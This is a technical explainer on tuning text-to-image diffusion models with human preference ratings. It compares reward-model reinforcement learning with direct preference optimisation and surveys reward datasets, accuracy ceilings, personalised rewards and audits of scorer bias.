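# Tuning image generators on human ratings with and without a reward model: bias and generalisation to new prompts

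## Two ways to tune an image generator on human ratings

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Most current generators are diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in many small steps. Training on large collections of captioned pictures pushes them to reproduce those collections, which is not quite the same as making what a user wants. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish et al., 2026) lists the usual faults: objects in the wrong number or colour, blurry pictures, and sometimes explicit or violent content that the user did not request.

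Developers therefore often train the generator further on human ratings. Raters compare two images for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. One way to use their choices is to train a second network to predict them, then adjust the generator, usually by reinforcement learning, until its images score well with that network. The other way is to train the generator directly on the pairs, so that preferred images become more likely and rejected ones less likely. Developers use both methods. For example, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) report in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* that Stability AI applied a direct method, Diffusion-DPO, to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3.

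### From noise to an image

Training a diffusion model starts with damage. A program takes a clean image x₀ and adds a little random noise to it, over and over, until after T rounds only noise remains. The network learns to undo the damage one round at a time. To make a new picture, the sampler begins with pure noise, x_T, and works backwards. At each step the network receives the current noisy image, the prompt c and the step number t, and predicts a slightly cleaner image. The sampler then draws the next image from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on that prediction:

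$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, μ for its prediction, and σ for the amount of fresh noise at that step. The network receives the prompt at every step, so the prompt influences the whole process of turning noise into an image. In Stable Diffusion and similar models, x is a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the final x into pixels.

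Tuning on preferences needs one more quantity, the likelihood of a finished image: how probable is it that the generator would make exactly this picture for this prompt? For a language model the answer is easy, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words (strictly, its tokens), each given the ones before. A diffusion model has no such shortcut. The same final picture can lie at the end of endlessly many noisy paths, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

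$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_{1:T}$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a real image model, because each x has thousands of dimensions and the path has many steps, but each factor inside it is simple. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used this fact in a method called DDPO, which treats every denoising step as a separate decision whose likelihood can be computed exactly, and gives the reward at the end. Another workaround doesn't use the path. It adds noise to the finished image at random levels and measures how well the network removes it, and a small average error means the image is likely. This estimate is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

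In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the loss function, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and found that the likelihood estimate mattered most. With the ELBO, their best method raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether the objects in the prompt appear correctly, from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours. That was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, an earlier method that uses step-by-step likelihoods. Two teams with the same reward and stated goal can therefore get quite different results for reasons unrelated to reward-model bias.

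### The goal that both routes share

A *preference pair* consists of two images made for the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater preferred. A *reward model* is a network trained on human ratings that gives an image and its prompt a single score, r(x, c). ImageReward, which comes up often below, is one. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one image is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two scores:

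$$P(x^w \text{ preferred to } x^l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c)\big)$$

If two images have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every image for one prompt would not change any prediction.

The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. A generator tuned only to raise its score can drift into strange images that the reward model happens to score highly. The *KL penalty* discourages this drift by growing as the generator moves away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_θ/p_ref) over the images that the tuned generator makes, which is zero when the two models agree. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov,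 Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the language-model paper that introduced direct preference tuning, gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Put together, the goal is to maximise, on average over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

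where β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big)$$

The probability of each image under p\* is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the total Z(c) so that the probabilities sum to one. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) proves that p\* maximises the objective for diffusion models with β equal to 1. In general, the objective equals β log Z(c) minus β times the KL divergence between p_θ and p\*. The first term does not depend on the generator, and the second is zero only when p_θ equals p\*.

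In practice, researchers can't compute the exact penalty because they can't compute the likelihood of a finished image. They usually add up the divergence at each denoising step instead, as *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) explains. Some leave the penalty out. Black and colleagues' objective for DDPO includes only expected reward, with limits on the size of each update. A comparison between DDPO and a direct method therefore also compares training without an explicit anchor to training with one.

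### One prompt, three images

Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a wall" and the generator can make only three images. In A the bicycle is blue, in B it is red but bent, and in C it is red and correctly shaped. The untuned generator mostly makes A. The numbers are invented, but the calculation uses the formula above.

| Image | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
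|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blue bicycle | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B: red but bent | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| C: correct | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.946 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to 2.15, and dividing by that sum gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06. B is still the most common image, though C scores higher, because C started with a much lower probability. At β = 0.25 the multipliers become 1, 55 and 2,981. C now has almost all the probability, and the average reward is 1.94, but the KL divergence rises from 0.3 to about 2.0.

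Errors in the reward grow in the same way. If the reward model wrongly gave A one extra point, that would multiply A's weight by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25. Tilting only reweights images that the reference model can already generate, so an image with zero probability under that model stays at zero whatever its reward.

### Why the two routes meet, and when they part

The reward route follows the recipe as written: fit r to the preference pairs, then push the generator towards p\*. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can read the solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

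$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The last term is hard to compute because Z(c) sums over every possible image. But it is the same for both images in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. The rater's choice can then be predicted using only the generator and its frozen copy. Direct preference tuning adjusts the generator so that these predictions fit the recorded choices. The score β log(p_θ/p_ref) is the generator's *implicit reward*.

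The table shows this at β = 1, where the implicit rewards of A, B and C are about −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the original rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z = 0.77, so the gaps between them are unchanged. With unlimited pairs, a reward model would learn those gaps, and reinforcement learning would then produce the fourth column. Direct tuning would fit the same gaps and produce the same column. In this ideal case, neither route is more biased than the other or more restricted in its prompts. The formula holds for each prompt separately, regardless of how many there are.

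The ideal case assumes that both networks are flexible enough. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption but kept unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can express the true reward but the generator cannot express the best distribution, the reward route does at least as well as the direct one, and in some cases strictly better. If the generator is flexible enough but the reward model is not, the direct route has the advantage. If both fall short, either route may do better. Network capacity can therefore cause the two routes to perform differently, as can data, optimisation and coverage.

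Shi and colleagues built a simple task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n samples, the error of direct tuning is at least of order d/n, while a reward learner that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to roughly (k log d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, that is 1,000/n against about 70/n. Nobody knows whether human taste in images is sparse in this sense, but the example shows that two methods with the same optimum can need different numbers of ratings to reach it.

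Coverage means, roughly, whether the images and prompts that matter appear in training. Here too the result can depend on the route. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which direct tuning, with unlimited pairs and exact optimisation, lowers the expected reward below that of the starting model. This outcome depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, and it can occur even when the reference model covers every answer. The reward route can also train on any number of extra prompts that no rater has seen, because a reward model can score the images, provided its scores remain reliable for those prompts. Direct tuning in its basic form is limited to the prompts in its rated pairs.

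### The common account and its three claims

Published papers tend to conclude the opposite. In the related-work section of *DSPO*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) write that reward tuning with ImageReward is "susceptible to bias and has limited generalization capabilities". They add that DDPO works within a small vocabulary and struggles with complex prompts, while Diffusion-DPO improves images for open vocabulary and needs no explicit reward model. They treat DDPO's problems as a sign that reward-based methods in general are limited.

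This passage is weak evidence. For the remark on bias, Cai and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on training a language-model assistant. Their reference for DDPO is the 2020 paper that introduced denoising diffusion models, and that paper contains no tuning on rewards. Their own experiments are on super-resolution, the sharpening of low-quality photographs. Human raters preferred the output of their new method to that of two baselines, DDPO and Diffusion-DPO, but the comparison did not vary the range of text prompts. The three claims may still be true, but the support for them has to come from other sources.

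"Vocabulary" has two meanings in this field. One is the fixed word list of the text encoder, the part of the generator that reads the prompt. *DreamBooth* (2022) describes this list as the learned vocabulary of its tokenizer. Tuning on ratings normally doesn't change that list, so a generator tuned only on animal names will still accept a prompt about a cathedral. In the common account, "vocabulary" means the range of prompts used in tuning. *Small-vocabulary prompts* come from a short or templated list, such as 45 animal names, while *open-vocabulary prompts* are free-form, like those users write. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) uses "training vocabulary" in this sense, for the 60 object classes in its training prompts.

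One can test the claim about ImageReward without tuning a generator, because the claim is about a scorer. The natural measure of generalisation is *preference accuracy* on prompts and generators absent from the scorer's training. This is the share of held-out preference pairs on which the scorer picks the same image as the human. To test for bias, one would compare images that differ in a single respect, such as style or a person's apparent sex, and check whether the score changes when raters' choices do not. A fair test would also apply both measures to the implicit reward of a directly tuned generator. If the raters themselves favour saturated colours, for example, both methods will learn that preference.

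The claim about DDPO combines a fact about past experiments with a supposed limit of the method. Black and colleagues trained on up to 398 prompts at once and reported gains on prompts outside the training set. That number is small, but it is the most they tried, not a known limit of the method. Several of their rewards also had nothing to do with ImageReward; one was the size of the compressed image file. Finding a limit would require running the same algorithm on progressively wider prompt sets and testing it on prompts held back from training. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) uses two splits of this kind. One trains on 50 animals and tests on new ones, and the other divides 3,200 varied prompts in four styles, with 600 per style for training and 200 for testing. The paper measures average reward, which tests whether the gain in score carries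 over but not whether people like the pictures. The 2026 study with 60 object classes suggests a gradual effect rather than a sharp boundary. First-try success rose in all three of its groups of prompts, but on prompts that the base model had never got right, it rose fastest when both objects were in the training vocabulary.

The claim about Diffusion-DPO has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that direct tuning improves images on free-form prompts, and a human comparison with the untuned generator on unseen prompts would settle it. The strong form is that direct tuning does so because it has no reward model. Testing this would require both methods to use the same starting generator, preference pairs and range of prompts. Rafailov and colleagues did not settle the question even for text. They tuned language models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. As judged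 by GPT-4, the models' summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time with direct tuning and 26% with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence and asked for a fuller study of how direct tuning generalises compared with an explicit reward model.

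## Collecting ratings and fitting a reward model

Both routes begin with human choices. Whoever collects them must first decide which prompts to use, which generators supply the images, and what the raters should look for. ImageReward, the scorer that the common account criticises, is a good example of these steps because Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) published the raters' full instructions along with the model.

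### Choosing prompts, images and raters

The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, with the resulting images. To get a varied sample, Xu and colleagues represented each prompt's meaning as a vector and linked each prompt to its 150 nearest neighbours. They then repeatedly picked prompts that had many unpicked neighbours. This gave 10,000 prompts, each with four to nine images from DiffusionDB. After two months of rating, 8,878 prompts had valid annotations, and nearly two thirds of those were about people or art.

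The raters worked for a commercial annotation company, and almost all had at least a college-level education. The team tested applicants and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators. For each prompt, one rater scored every image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, for fidelity (realistic shapes, no extra legs) and overall, then ranked the images from best to worst. According to the manual, fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the prompt, except when an image matches clearly better and is only slightly worse in the other two respects.

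Any of these decisions can bias the finished scorer. All the images came from Stable Diffusion, so the training data didn't include other generators' typical faults. Screening applicants makes the labels more consistent, but it also selects people who share the researchers' taste. The prompts were mostly in English, and the raters received machine translations into Chinese. If a term remained obscure, the manual allowed them to judge the image as a whole. A deformed hand is easy to see without understanding the prompt, so the labels may reflect image quality more reliably than how well the image matches the prompt's finer details. The audits in the next section examine whether such choices also produce demographic or aesthetic bias.

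A ranking of k images contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four images and 36 for nine. The rating form had five slots that each held up to two images, so a ranking of nine images had at least four ties and gave at most 32 usable pairs. If every pair has equal weight in training, a prompt with nine images can count five times as much as a prompt with four. In total the rankings gave 136,892 pairs, or about 15 per prompt. The pairs for a given prompt are not independent, because they all come from one person's ranking.

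### Fitting the scores

The reward model starts with arbitrary scores, and training adjusts them until they predict the raters' choices. The quantity to minimise follows from the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x^w,c)-r_\phi(x^l,c)\big)\Big]$$

Here φ stands for the reward model's weights, xʷ for the preferred image and xˡ for the rejected one. The average runs over all preference pairs.

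If two images' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring image has a 73% predicted chance of winning. The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the rater prefers that image, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if the rater prefers the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is equal in size to the probability the model gave the rejected image. Training therefore widens the gap after a correct prediction, with a gradient of size 0.27, and narrows it after a wrong one, with a gradient of size 0.73.

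Suppose 100 people judge this pair and 73 prefer the higher-scoring image. The pushes on the gap cancel, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, so the gap stays at 1. The score therefore reflects how often people choose an image over another, not how strongly they prefer it or why. ImageReward's data had only one rater per prompt, so this balance could arise only across many similar pairs.

Xu and colleagues started from BLIP, a network already trained on captioned pictures, and added a small module that turns its combined image and text features into one number. The model quickly overfitted, meaning that it memorised the training pairs and did worse on new ones. Freezing 70% of BLIP's transformer layers gave the best result in a search over training settings. A version built on CLIP, an older network that matches images with text, reached 62.98% preference accuracy, compared with 65.14% for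 the BLIP version trained on the same 8,000 or so prompts.

### What 65% accuracy means

ImageReward's 65.14% accuracy was measured on 6,399 pairs of images from 466 test prompts. Guessing would give 50%, and BLIP's measure of how well image and text match gives 57.76%. On a separate set of 40 prompts, Xu and colleagues found that two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and that ImageReward agreed with an annotator equally often. Two researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time.

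A scorer can sometimes agree with raters more than 65.3% of the time, the rate at which two raters agree with each other, because it can learn the majority's choice, while each rater has personal quirks. Suppose the same share p of raters prefers the more popular image in every pair. Two random raters then agree with probability p² + (1−p)². Setting this to 0.653 gives p = 0.78, so a scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a random rater 78% of the time. At the other extreme, raters might be unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two raters would still agree 65.3% of the time, but no scorer could beat that rate. The ceiling for these raters therefore lies between 65% and 78%, depending on how their disagreement is spread over the pairs.

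The ceiling for the 466 test prompts may be different again, because Xu and colleagues took them from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. This probably makes the test labels cleaner, but it also makes the result less informative about people whose taste differs from the researchers'.

More data of the same kind raised accuracy only slightly, from 63.07% with 1,000 training prompts to 63.18% with 2,000, 64.71% with 4,000 and 65.14% with 8,000. Xu and colleagues expected further gains from a larger dataset, but they also named the single rater per prompt as a weakness. If label noise is what limits accuracy, having several people rate each training pair might help more than adding prompts.

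A scorer that is wrong on a third of pairs can still be useful, because its errors partly average out. Xu and colleagues asked people to rank six generators, and ImageReward's average scores put all six in the same order. In another test, people chose the best of eight images for each prompt. ImageReward gave that image its highest score 39.6% of the time, against 12.5% for a random guess. The scorer's errors matter more when it is used to tune a generator, because the generator drifts towards images that the scorer overrates.

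### Web users and cleaned prompts

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings from visitors to a website instead of hired raters. Anyone could type a prompt, see two images and click the better one or declare a tie. The site then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user chose again. Visitors came from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The version used for training had 583,747 examples from 4,375 users.

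This design's great advantage is that the person judging the image is also the person who wanted it. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on these choices to produce a scorer, PickScore. On 500 test examples, PickScore scored 70.5%, while friends and colleagues of the research team, who had not written the prompts and did not know what the user had in mind, scored 68.0%. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this test, which gives half a point for some ties. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but the 2.5-point gap is not much larger than the standard error of a score on 500 examples, which is roughly two points. It is safer to conclude that outsiders find another person's preference hard to guess, and that a scorer can do about as well as they can.

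Self-selection has its own drawbacks. Little is known about who these users were, and the most active ones contributed far more choices than others. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples used a prompt that appeared more than 50 times, though such prompts made up only 4.7% of the distinct ones. Kirstain and colleagues had partly corrected for this by giving each example less weight the more often its prompt appeared, but a few heavy users could still dominate the data by using many different prompts. They also noticed that PickScore often chose a prettier image than plain CLIP did, and that this image sometimes followed the prompt less closely.

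Wu and colleagues hired 50 raters and seven checkers and collected 798,090 choices. They objected to the prompts in DiffusionDB because a generator can't respond to words that were missing from its training data, and because the style terms in a long string often contradict each other. Of those prompts, 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of an art website, and 15% name one artist, Greg Rutkowski. So they had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence, and added captions of ordinary photographs.

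Cleaning the prompts removes one bias but may introduce another. In one example, the original prompt asks for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, among other styles, and the rewritten version asks only for a regal depiction of her. Raters who see the short version can't reward an image for matching the requested style. A scorer trained on their choices therefore has less training data on style instructions, which real users often write.

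The instructions to raters encouraged the same tendency. Raters were to rank an image with better looks and fidelity above a badly distorted one, even if the distorted one matched the prompt better. In the manual's example, a well-drawn cat with elf ears ranks above a malformed cat for a prompt describing a cat with two horns. Raters were to rely on the prompt mainly when two images looked about equally good.

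The resulting scorer, HPSv2, reached 83.3% accuracy on its own test pairs. This isn't directly comparable with ImageReward's 65%, because HPSv2's test had many pairs in which one image was clearly better, and any competent scorer does well on those. The test images came from nine generators of very uneven quality, and ten people judged each set. When one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, raters agreed with each other 93.1% of the time and HPSv2 was right on 98.8% of pairs. When the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion, agreement fell to 65.2% and accuracy to 72.0%. Wu and colleagues also chose their training settings by accuracy on the test set, though most of the settings they tried differed by less than half a point.

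These data can be used to check the ceiling calculation. Two individuals agreed on 78.1% of pairs overall, which implies a ceiling between 78% and 87%. The measured agreement between one person and the group average was 85.0%, which is within that range. HPSv2 scored 83.3%, which is higher than the agreement between two individuals and 1.7 points below the agreement between one person and the group average.

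### Scorers built on multimodal language models

By 2025 generators had changed a great deal, but existing reward models had been trained on images from older ones. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.17 million image pairs, including images from newer generators such as FLUX and high-quality photographs. Nine to nineteen people judged each pair, except for a portion taken from Midjourney users' choices, and the team kept only pairs with high agreement. Instead of CLIP or BLIP, they used Qwen2-VL, a seven-billion-parameter language model that also takes images as input.

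Ma and colleagues tested older scorers and their own on four sets of held-out pairs. The table gives preference accuracy in per cent. The aesthetic predictor in the last row scores the image without using the prompt.

| Scorer | ImageReward's pairs | Pick-a-Pic's pairs | HPSv2's pairs | HPSv3's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
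| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |

The last column supports the complaint that ImageReward generalises poorly. On pairs that include newer generators, it does slightly worse than a scorer that ignores the prompt. The same is true on HPSv2's pairs, where the raters' instructions and the wide quality gaps both favour a scorer that considers only appearance. PickScore and HPSv2 also drop sharply on the newest pairs, but HPSv3 reaches 76.9%, so the weakness is not inherent to reward models. Results in the first column differ little between the preference-trained scorers. HPSv3 has a far larger backbone and many times more training data than ImageReward, yet it does less than two points better there. Noise in single-rater labels would explain this, although differences between the two sets of instructions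 could contribute.

Most of HPSv3's improvement came from the backbone. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP model on the new data, it reached 63.5% accuracy on the newest pairs, no better than HPSv2. A two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the seven-billion version 76.3%. A new loss function added the last 0.6 points. It treats each score as a normal distribution instead of a fixed number, so the model can represent uncertainty. If two images' average scores differ by 1 and each score has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring image is about 68%, compared with 73% for fixed scores.

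Keeping only image pairs with high rater agreement reduces noise, but it also removes the cases where tastes differ. When raters are unanimous, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two images' reward scores grows, so the data set no upper limit on the gap. The size of a gap may then be a poor guide to how people would split on a contested pair.

Generators kept improving after HPSv3. *HPSv3++* (2026) introduces 212,000 pairs of images, all made by the recent generator Qwen-Image, so raters compared images from the same generator, as in reinforcement learning. They judged looks and prompt match separately. On the test pairs, ImageReward was right 58.5% of the time about looks and 63.6% about prompt match. HPSv3 scored 74.8% and 73.3%, and HPSv3++, a new scorer trained partly on these data, scored 79.1% and 88.1%.

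UnifiedReward, another scorer built on a multimodal language model, got 57.9% and 67.1% on the same pairs. It did no better than ImageReward on looks, so a large multimodal backbone is evidently not enough without suitable ratings. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes UnifiedReward as a single model that judges both image generation and image understanding. A later version has a 27-billion-parameter backbone and, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), was trained on both comparisons and individual ratings, covering text-to-image generation, image editing and video.

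The results for HPSv3 and HPSv3++ are probably somewhat inflated. The HPSv3++ paper used HPSv3 and a second model to check the human labels, and threw out a label when both models disagreed with it. This removes some of the pairs that HPSv3 got wrong. HPSv3++ also had the advantage of training on images from the same generator. Even so, their lead over ImageReward is large.

Training a model to predict preferences more accurately can make it worse at matching captions to images. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested scorers' visual understanding by pairing each image with one right and one wrong caption, so that the image's appearance could not influence the answer. On Winoground, where the two captions describe the same things in different arrangements, ImageReward was correct 56.8% of the time and HPSv3 66.9%. Qwen2.5-VL,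 which Su and colleagues give as HPSv3's starting point, scored 83.4% with no preference training. Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL as HPSv3's backbone, so part of this gap may come from comparing different versions. But Su and colleagues saw similar drops in accuracy when they trained a smaller model themselves, and training only its last four layers did not prevent them.

Their explanation starts by splitting the score into two parts:

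$$r(x,c)=a(x)+m(x,c)$$

An image's score for a prompt is the sum of two parts, a and m. The first, a, is the image's average score over all prompts and captures its general attractiveness. The remainder, m, depends on how well the image fits this prompt. In an ordinary pair, two images for the same prompt differ in both parts, and the model can lower its loss by learning a alone. If the pair has one image and two prompts, a is the same for both and cancels, so the model can improve only by learning m.

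Su and colleagues converted existing question-and-answer datasets about pictures into 37,444 such pairs and mixed them with ImageReward's data. The resulting two-billion-parameter scorer reached 66.3% on ImageReward's test pairs, close to HPSv3, and was much better at image understanding. They also used it to choose the best of 50 images from SD-Turbo, a fast generator. On GenEval, 64.5% of the chosen images were correct, compared with 62.4% for the next-best scorer.

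Researchers still use the older scorers. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on faster generators, includes PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 among its evaluation metrics. Researchers also use reward models to label pairs for direct preference tuning, as *Follow-Your-Preference++* points out. A generator tuned on those pairs can inherit the scorer's errors, even though the tuning itself uses no reward model.

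### When raters want different things

Some disagreement between raters is a real difference in taste rather than noise. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer vivid colours and 40% always prefer muted ones. A single score fitted to their pooled choices rates vivid images higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If a generator starts out making both kinds equally often, the formula for the best distribution p\* gives 60% vivid images at β = 1, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, the ratio of 1.5 to 1 is raised to the tenth power, so 98% of images are vivid and only 2% are the muted kind that 40% of raters prefer. Direct tuning has the same optimum, so dropping the reward model would not help.

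One remedy is to fit a separate reward for each person. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, first had a vision-language model label 50,000 images with about 500 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood. They compressed these attributes into 50 dimensions and trained a network to score any image on each of them. User u's reward is a weighted sum of those scores:

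$$r_u(c,x)=\lambda_u^{\top}s(c,x),\qquad \lambda_u=G+b_u$$

Here s is the list of 50 scores, G holds the weights common to everyone, and b_u holds the user's deviations from those weights. The Bradley–Terry loss fits the weights to the user's past choices. A penalty keeps b_u small unless the evidence supports a deviation, which matters when someone has rated only a dozen pairs.

Bai and colleagues compared personal weights with one shared set of weights for 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding out 50 pairs per user. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of choices and shared weights predicted 69.5%. The gain was at least 5.5 percentage points in every group of users, including those with only 11 to 20 training pairs. So a good part of what looks like noise when everyone shares a single score can be predicted by accounting for who is choosing.

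The true gain for an ordinary user may be smaller. Everyone in the test had rated at least 61 pairs, so they were among the site's more active users. The website also keeps the winning image on screen for the next comparison. If pairs from one session ended up in both the training and the test data, some of the gain could reflect repeated images and prompts instead of users' lasting tastes.

Bai and colleagues also used each user's reward to personalise images, adjusting the starting noise to raise the reward while leaving Stable Diffusion 3.5 unchanged. GPT-5.5, given a profile of the user's recorded choices, chose the personalised image in 63.0% of comparisons. No human judged these images, so the result depends on how well GPT-5.5's choices match the users' own. PickScore scored the personalised image higher only 47.6% of the time. If the profile-based judgements are right, a general scorer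 like PickScore can miss improvements that matter to the individual user.

Another remedy is to keep the criteria separate. HPSv3++ has separate labels for looks and prompt match, though the model still combines what it learns into one number. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) replaces the opaque score with a weighted list of written criteria, because a generator can raise a single score through brightness or saturation without matching the prompt. Written criteria make it easier to see why an image scored well, but someone still has to choose the weights, and people with different tastes would choose different ones.

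## Testing a reward model for bias before using it

Preference accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, whether the mistake is random or goes in the same direction whenever a picture is dark, is full of detail, or shows a Black doctor. Consistent mistakes do the most harm in tuning. Auditing the reward model before tuning is a way to check for them, and it requires only scoring some images and asking some people for their judgments.

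### Separating bias from taste

A reward model has a *bias* when some feature of an image systematically affects its score much more than it affects raters' choices. If raters prefer warm light, a reward model that favours warm light is correct, even if that preference seems undesirable. Testing for bias therefore requires human choices on the same images that the model scores.

Take pairs of images that differ only in having warm or cool light. Suppose raters pick the warm version 52% of the time, while the scorer rates it 0.6 points higher in every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52% share corresponds to a gap of log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08, whereas a gap of 0.6 predicts 65%. The remaining 0.52 points are bias. Now tune a generator that starts out making both versions equally often, with β at 0.25. Using the raters' own gap, the formula for the best distribution p\* gives 58% warm images.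 Using the scorer's gap, it gives 92%. (The numbers are invented. Real scorers use different scales, so an auditor should first find the multiplier that makes the scores fit ordinary held-out pairs.)

Raters can pass on a preference they weren't asked for, such as one for attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four portraits and led them to believe that all were AI-generated. Two in each set were real photographs, so rendering faults couldn't affect the comparison between those two. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge only fidelity and quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference (p = 0.028).

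The researchers then edited 100 portraits along 40 attributes, one attribute at a time, and correlated the strength of each edit with the score. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS, another preference-trained scorer (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). This may be because ImageReward's instructions to raters stressed fidelity, though the scorers also differ in many other ways. For plain CLIP, which has no preference training, attractiveness was not among the top five.

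By the definition above, this is probably taste rather than bias, since the scorers' ratings are skewed in the same direction as people's. The error comes from the raters, who were supposed to judge fidelity but partly judged looks, so checking the scorer against its own raters would never reveal it. Fixing it requires changing the instructions or the choice of raters, and the study suggests that instructions alone reduce the effect without removing it.

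### Images with a lot of detail

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to images for having too much in them. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the prompt t and the part it doesn't:

$$I(v)=I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)$$

CLIP's score, they propose, behaves roughly like this:

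$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Extra detail in an image increases the denominator. Say the prompt holds 10 units of information. An image that shares 8 of them and adds 8 of its own scores 8/√160, or 0.63. A richer image that shares 9 and adds 27 scores 9/√360, or 0.47, although it covers the prompt better. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP computes the angle between two vectors, but it leads to a testable prediction.

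For the test, Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts from DiffusionDB and a set of photo captions, and had language models add detail to them. Six generators made images from both versions. According to the appendix of *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, CLIP, BLIP and all the preference-trained scorers gave lower scores to the images from the more detailed prompts.

The drops vary a lot in size. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, ImageReward's average fell from 0.955 to 0.914 and PickScore's from 22.034 to 22.012. The two scales aren't comparable, but Ba and colleagues also tuned this generator against each scorer, so each drop can be compared with the rise after tuning. ImageReward's drop is about 40% of its rise, while PickScore's is about 3%, which is negligible.

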